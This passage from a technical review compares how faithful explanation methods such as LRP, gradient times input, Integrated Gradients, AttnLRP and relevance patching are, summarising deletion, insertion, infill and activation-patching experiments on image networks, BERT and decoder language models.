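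| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |

Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score of the methods in the study, on both networks. This may be because it picks out scattered single pixels. Deleting them quickly damages the picture, but inserting them into a blank image doesn't produce anything recognisable. Grad-CAM highlights larger connected areas, which favours it in the insertion test. Which of the two methods appears more faithful could therefore depend on which test is reported.

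Zhang and McMillan also showed that a method can get a high insertion score for the wrong reasons. They searched for maps that directly maximise the score. On ResNet-50 these maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method in the study, but they were fragmented and had the worst deletion score. When the same search started from a black image, it almost always produced a pattern that the network assigned to the requested class.

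To find out why, Zhang and McMillan switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, one at a time, until the class's probability fell by at least half. They then repeated the insertion test without these channels. The optimised maps kept 79% of their score on VGG-16 and 82% on ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM kept 39% and 43%. The optimised maps had mostly raised the output through features the network had not relied on for the original image. They acknowledge that more natural replacements, such as ROAD's, might reduce this effect.

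A smaller comparison on DeiT-Small, a Vision Transformer, included AttnLRP. AttnLRP had by far the best deletion score, 0.061 against 0.165 to 0.243 for the six other methods (lower is better). Its insertion score was 0.518, and four of the other methods scored higher (higher is better). The comparison did not include gradient saliency or gradient times input, so it doesn't show whether AttnLRP's rules improve on an ordinary gradient.

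## Which is more faithful in tests on text and language models?

Relevance scores beat gradient scores in several published tests on text, but few of these tests included gradient times input, the gradient method most similar to relevance. Most also removed words in only one way, and recent work shows that removing them differently can reverse which of two methods ranks higher. Relevance had a larger lead in one test on the internal components of language models, where it predicted the effect of changing a component much better than the gradient did.

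### Deleting words from film reviews

In 2017, Arras and colleagues tested LRP on an LSTM network that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The network reads each sentence in both directions and represents each word by an embedding of 60 numbers. It classified 46.3% of the test sentences correctly, and 82.9% when it only had to separate positive from negative. They compared LRP with a gradient method that scores each input number by its squared partial derivative. For both methods, a word's score was the sum of the scores of its 60 numbers.

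To test the scores, they deleted up to five words from each of the 1,849 test sentences that had at least ten words. They deleted a word by setting its embedding to zero. Each score was for the sentence's true class. In sentences that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first, which should lower accuracy. In the other sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first, which should remove the words that had misled the network and raise accuracy.

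LRP had the strongest effect in both cases. On the misclassified sentences, deleting words by their squared derivatives worked worse than deleting them at random. A square is never negative, so the lowest scores belong to words with little influence, not to words that count against the class. For the class "very positive", the lowest squared derivatives in the whole test set fell on words such as "into", "that" and "of", while the lowest relevance scores fell on "wrong", "forgettable" and "predictable". The highest squared derivatives included "broken-down" and "lackadaisical", whose meanings are strong but not positive.

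The sign of a word's relevance also depended on its context, which an unsigned score cannot show. In explanations of the class "very negative", negations such as "n't" and "not" had negative relevance before words like "waste" or "horrible" and positive relevance before words like "funny" or "good".

Like the 2015 test on images, the experiment compared LRP with an unsigned gradient that was not multiplied by the input, so we can't tell how much of LRP's lead came from avoiding derivatives.

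Arras and colleagues also reported that LRP identified relevant words better than squared derivatives on a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. That network has one layer of ReLUs, a max-pooling layer and a linear output layer. Its LRP scores differ from gradient times input only because of a small stabilising constant and the way LRP distributes the biases. LRP probably did better than squared derivatives here mainly because its scores keep the sign and include multiplication by the input.

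### Transformers against gradient times input

In 2022, Ali and colleagues included the missing control, a comparison with ordinary gradient times input. Their version of LRP for transformers, CP-LRP, is gradient times input with the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisors held constant. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of holding both constant, and they also tested each change separately.

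Ali and colleagues tested their method on film reviews, tweets labelled for sentiment, hate or emotion, and utterances labelled for emotion or sentiment. Two further tasks used transformers that process graphs, one for handwritten digits and one for molecules. They added or removed parts of the input in order of the scores each method gave them, and tracked the model's output. They compared their method with others, including the attention weights of the last layer, attention rollout and a method that combines attention with gradients. They report that theirs outperformed all of these in most of the tasks.

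This is better evidence against the gradient than the LSTM test, because the two methods differ so little. CP-LRP still used the ordinary slopes of the activation functions, so its advantage came from ignoring how the input changes the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisors. The result doesn't show that leaving out all derivatives would help.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reports that AttnLRP, the 2024 method that also passes relevance through the attention weights, did better than CP-LRP in tests that insert or delete parts of the input. When the paper compared the two methods by a different standard, CP-LRP did better.

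### Predicting the effect of a missing word

The paper used versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, trained to classify film reviews from SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains long reviews. For each text, the researchers masked one token at a time, so that the model could not attend to it, and recorded the change in the score of the predicted class. They then correlated each method's scores with these leave-one-out effects.

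They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant. The "removal gap" in the table is the difference in remaining output between the two orders, so a larger gap is better.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
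| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out, but AttnLRP had a slightly larger removal gap. AttnLRP was better at identifying the words whose removal hurt the prediction most. Removing its top words first left an output of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. CP-LRP was better at identifying the words that hardly mattered, with an output of 1.00 after their removal, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP. On IMDB, the two methods had almost the same correlation with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP had the larger removal gap.

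The last row shows that leave-one-out is an imperfect standard. On IMDB, its removal gap was less than half that of either LRP method. A long review may praise a film in several places, so removing one word of praise changes little, even though the praise as a whole determines the prediction. For the IMDB removal test, the researchers removed blocks of 16 tokens, which captures more of these joint effects. A method can therefore correlate weakly with leave-one-out and still predict the effect of larger removals well.

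To find which layers the disagreement came from, the researchers replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in only some layers. On SST, switching only the last six layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for switching all 12. Switching layers 3 to 12 gave a removal gap of 0.95, larger than either method gave alone. The paper concludes that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and late layers. One suggested reason is that attention can look evenly spread when the scores behind it are large but similar. Removing one token can then have a large effect that the local slope does not capture.

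The results on IMDB fit this conclusion less well. The highest correlation there, 0.30, came from switching only the early and middle layers. Switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20 but increased the removal gap from 6.36 to 6.67. The two measures therefore support different conclusions about which layers cause the error.

Integrated Gradients did badly on both collections, but it was the only gradient method in the BERT test, so the result doesn't show how gradient saliency or gradient times input would have done. The researchers divided each text's scores by their total before computing the correlation, which reverses every sign when the total is negative. If this happened for some texts, it could have pulled the average correlation of Integrated Gradients towards zero.

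### Rankings on text and on images

A method that does well on images may do badly on text. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, ranked nine explanation methods on four text classification networks under each of ten measures of faithfulness. They then averaged the ranks, so the best possible average is 1.

| Method | Film reviews, LSTM | Film reviews, transformer | News, LSTM | News, transformer |
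|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

DeepLIFT is the method in this table most similar to LRP. Gradient saliency ranked ahead of it on all four networks, though only by 0.1 on the last, but DeepLIFT ranked ahead on all six image tasks in the same study. Occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records the change in the output, ranked ahead of gradient saliency on every text network, but it had an advantage because the ten measures also remove parts of the input.

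Guo and colleagues ran LRP only on images. Among 15 methods, its average rank was between 4.5 and 5.4 on convolutional networks, but 10.2 and 12.0 on a transformer. Good results for LRP on convolutional networks are therefore weak evidence that it would do well on language models, nearly all of which are transformers.

### Deletion or replacement?

Deleting words leaves unnatural text, and a language model may respond to the broken grammar instead of the missing evidence. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) measured how much the removal method matters. For each explanation, Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the same collection, which they call retrieval infill. They excluded replacement words that would give away the answer.

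Their score is the share of the model's original signal that survives:

$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

They illustrate it with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. An empty input scores 0.50. Suppose an explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, which keeps 79% of the phrase's original margin over the empty input. Replacing them with random words gives 0.61, which keeps only 39%.

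A percentage like this is hard to interpret alone because some other pair of words might do equally well, so Basu and Chakraborty compared each selection with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of these that the explanation beats, and 50% is no better than chance. In the example, the win rate is 92% with deletion and 68% with infill.

One study tested two kinds of scores, attention weights and gradients, on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English data sets. In deletion tests, the gradient did worse than random selection in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and data set, and attention did so in 4. In many of the bad cases, the highest gradient scores went to small words at the start of the sentence, such as "a".

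Changing the removal method could also change which explanation looked better. One data set, e-SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. On this task, the model Llama 3.2 gave the following win rates:

| Scores | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention is slightly ahead with deletion, but with infill it is worse than random and far behind the gradient. This is the most extreme case in the study. Switching from deletion to infill moved only 5 of the 28 attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

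Deletion tended to give higher win rates than infill on short texts, but infill gave higher win rates for most models on long film reviews. Deleting 80% of a long review damages it so badly that even a good selection may not help.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. For the older model GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate was 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. But GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of these questions correctly, about the same as guessing among three answers. A low win rate there may mean that GPT-2 had little basis for its answers, not that the explanation method is poor.

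Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT. On long film reviews, the top tokens from the plain gradient preserved 52% of the signal, while those from Integrated Gradients preserved 15%. On short review sentences the order reversed, with 39% for the gradient and 49% for Integrated Gradients. We therefore can't infer how the plain gradient would do on BERT from a poor result for Integrated Gradients, such as the one in the leave-one-out study.

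### Keeping the same amount of text

Another way to avoid broken sentences is to use a soft test, which removes words at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. For example, a word with a score of 0.9 stays in the text 90% of the time. The test then measures how much the model's probabilities for the next word change.

Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that testing whether the kept words are enough to preserve the prediction favours methods with high average scores, because these methods keep more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradient saliency kept 21 and DeepLIFT kept 20. The random scores did better on the test, with a result of 0.132 compared with 0.087 for each of the other two.

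Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power $\alpha$, which they choose so that the average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The ranking of the words stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 5% to 95% and measured the area under the resulting curve.

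The table shows averages over five data sets. The "keeping" score measures how well the important words preserve the output, and the "removing" score measures how much the output changes without them. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Llama, keeping | Llama, removing | Mistral, keeping | Mistral, removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
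| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

When all methods kept the same amount of text, the gradient methods and DeepLIFT were almost tied. On Mistral, random scores did as well as Integrated Gradients on the removing test and slightly better than the other two gradient methods. In the curves that Huang and Chan discuss in detail, most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 50%. They don't know whether this is because the model needs much of the surrounding text to do its task or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

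The LSTM and BERT tests removed the same number of words for every method, so unequal amounts of text are not a problem for them. But the LSTM test removed words only by setting their embeddings to zero, and the BERT test only by masking tokens. LRP's lead in these tests could grow, shrink or disappear with another kind of removal. Neither of the 2026 papers tested LRP, so they give reasons to repeat the comparison but do not show what the result would be.

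### Estimating the effect of internal components

Researchers who study how a language model works often want to know which of its internal components produce a behaviour, not which words matter. Activation patching, described earlier, answers this by experiment, with one run for each component whose value is swapped for its value from a second prompt. Unlike a deleted word, the new value comes from a complete sentence, although the model would not normally combine it with the rest of the first prompt. Attribution patching, the faster estimate, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. If $n_{\text{first}}$ and $n_{\text{second}}$ are a component's values on the two prompts and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the behaviour, the estimated effect is

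$$(n_{\text{second}} - n_{\text{first}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps this formula but replaces the derivative with the factor that LRP would multiply by the component's value to get its relevance. This method, called relevance patching, takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

They tested both estimates on a standard task in which the model has to name the recipient of an object. After "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", the right continuation is "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swaps the two people's roles. The behaviour $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. They used 100 pairs of prompts and eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

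For each model, they computed how well the two estimates correlated with the true effects from activation patching. They did this for the outputs of the attention blocks, the outputs of the MLP blocks (the ordinary layers of units between the attention blocks) and the residual stream (the running sum to which all blocks add their outputs). Relevance patching did better across the range of models. The difference was larger for the MLP outputs and the residual stream than for the attention outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

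### Why relevance patching helps and where it can fail

Relevance patching changes several parts of the backward pass at once. It holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisors constant, splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors, and replaces the slope of each activation function with its output-to-input ratio. The comparison with attribution patching doesn't show which change matters most.

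The ratio and the slope can even have opposite signs. GELU, a common activation function in language models, equals $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its output-to-input ratio is therefore $\Phi(z)$, which is always positive. At a pre-activation of −1 the ratio is 0.16, but the slope is −0.08, because GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises and is still falling at −1.

The ratio is not always the better choice for patching. Suppose a component with a value of 3 feeds a single tanh unit whose output we want to explain. The table shows the effect of replacing the 3 with another value.

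| New value | True effect | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.995 | −0.030 | −0.995 |
| 2 | −0.031 | −0.010 | −0.332 |

The ratio is the average slope between 0 and 3, so relevance patching is exact when the new value is 0. When the new value is 2, its estimate is more than ten times the true effect, while the gradient's is about a third of it. DeepLIFT's factor would be exact in both rows with the second prompt as the baseline, because it uses the average slope between the two actual values. The high correlations on real models show that such errors did not dominate in the test, but the theory does not rule them out.

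Relevance patching as described here also can't estimate the effect of the queries and keys, because it treats the attention weights as constants. Kramár and colleagues' correction suits these components better because it recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key.

The evidence for relevance patching comes mainly from one task with a few sentence templates, where it was compared with ordinary attribution patching, the weakest gradient method available. In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with a stronger method, Integrated Gradients. They looked for the features that Pythia-70M, their smallest model, uses to match a verb to its subject. Relevance patching identified sets of features about as faithfully as Integrated Gradients did, with less computation.
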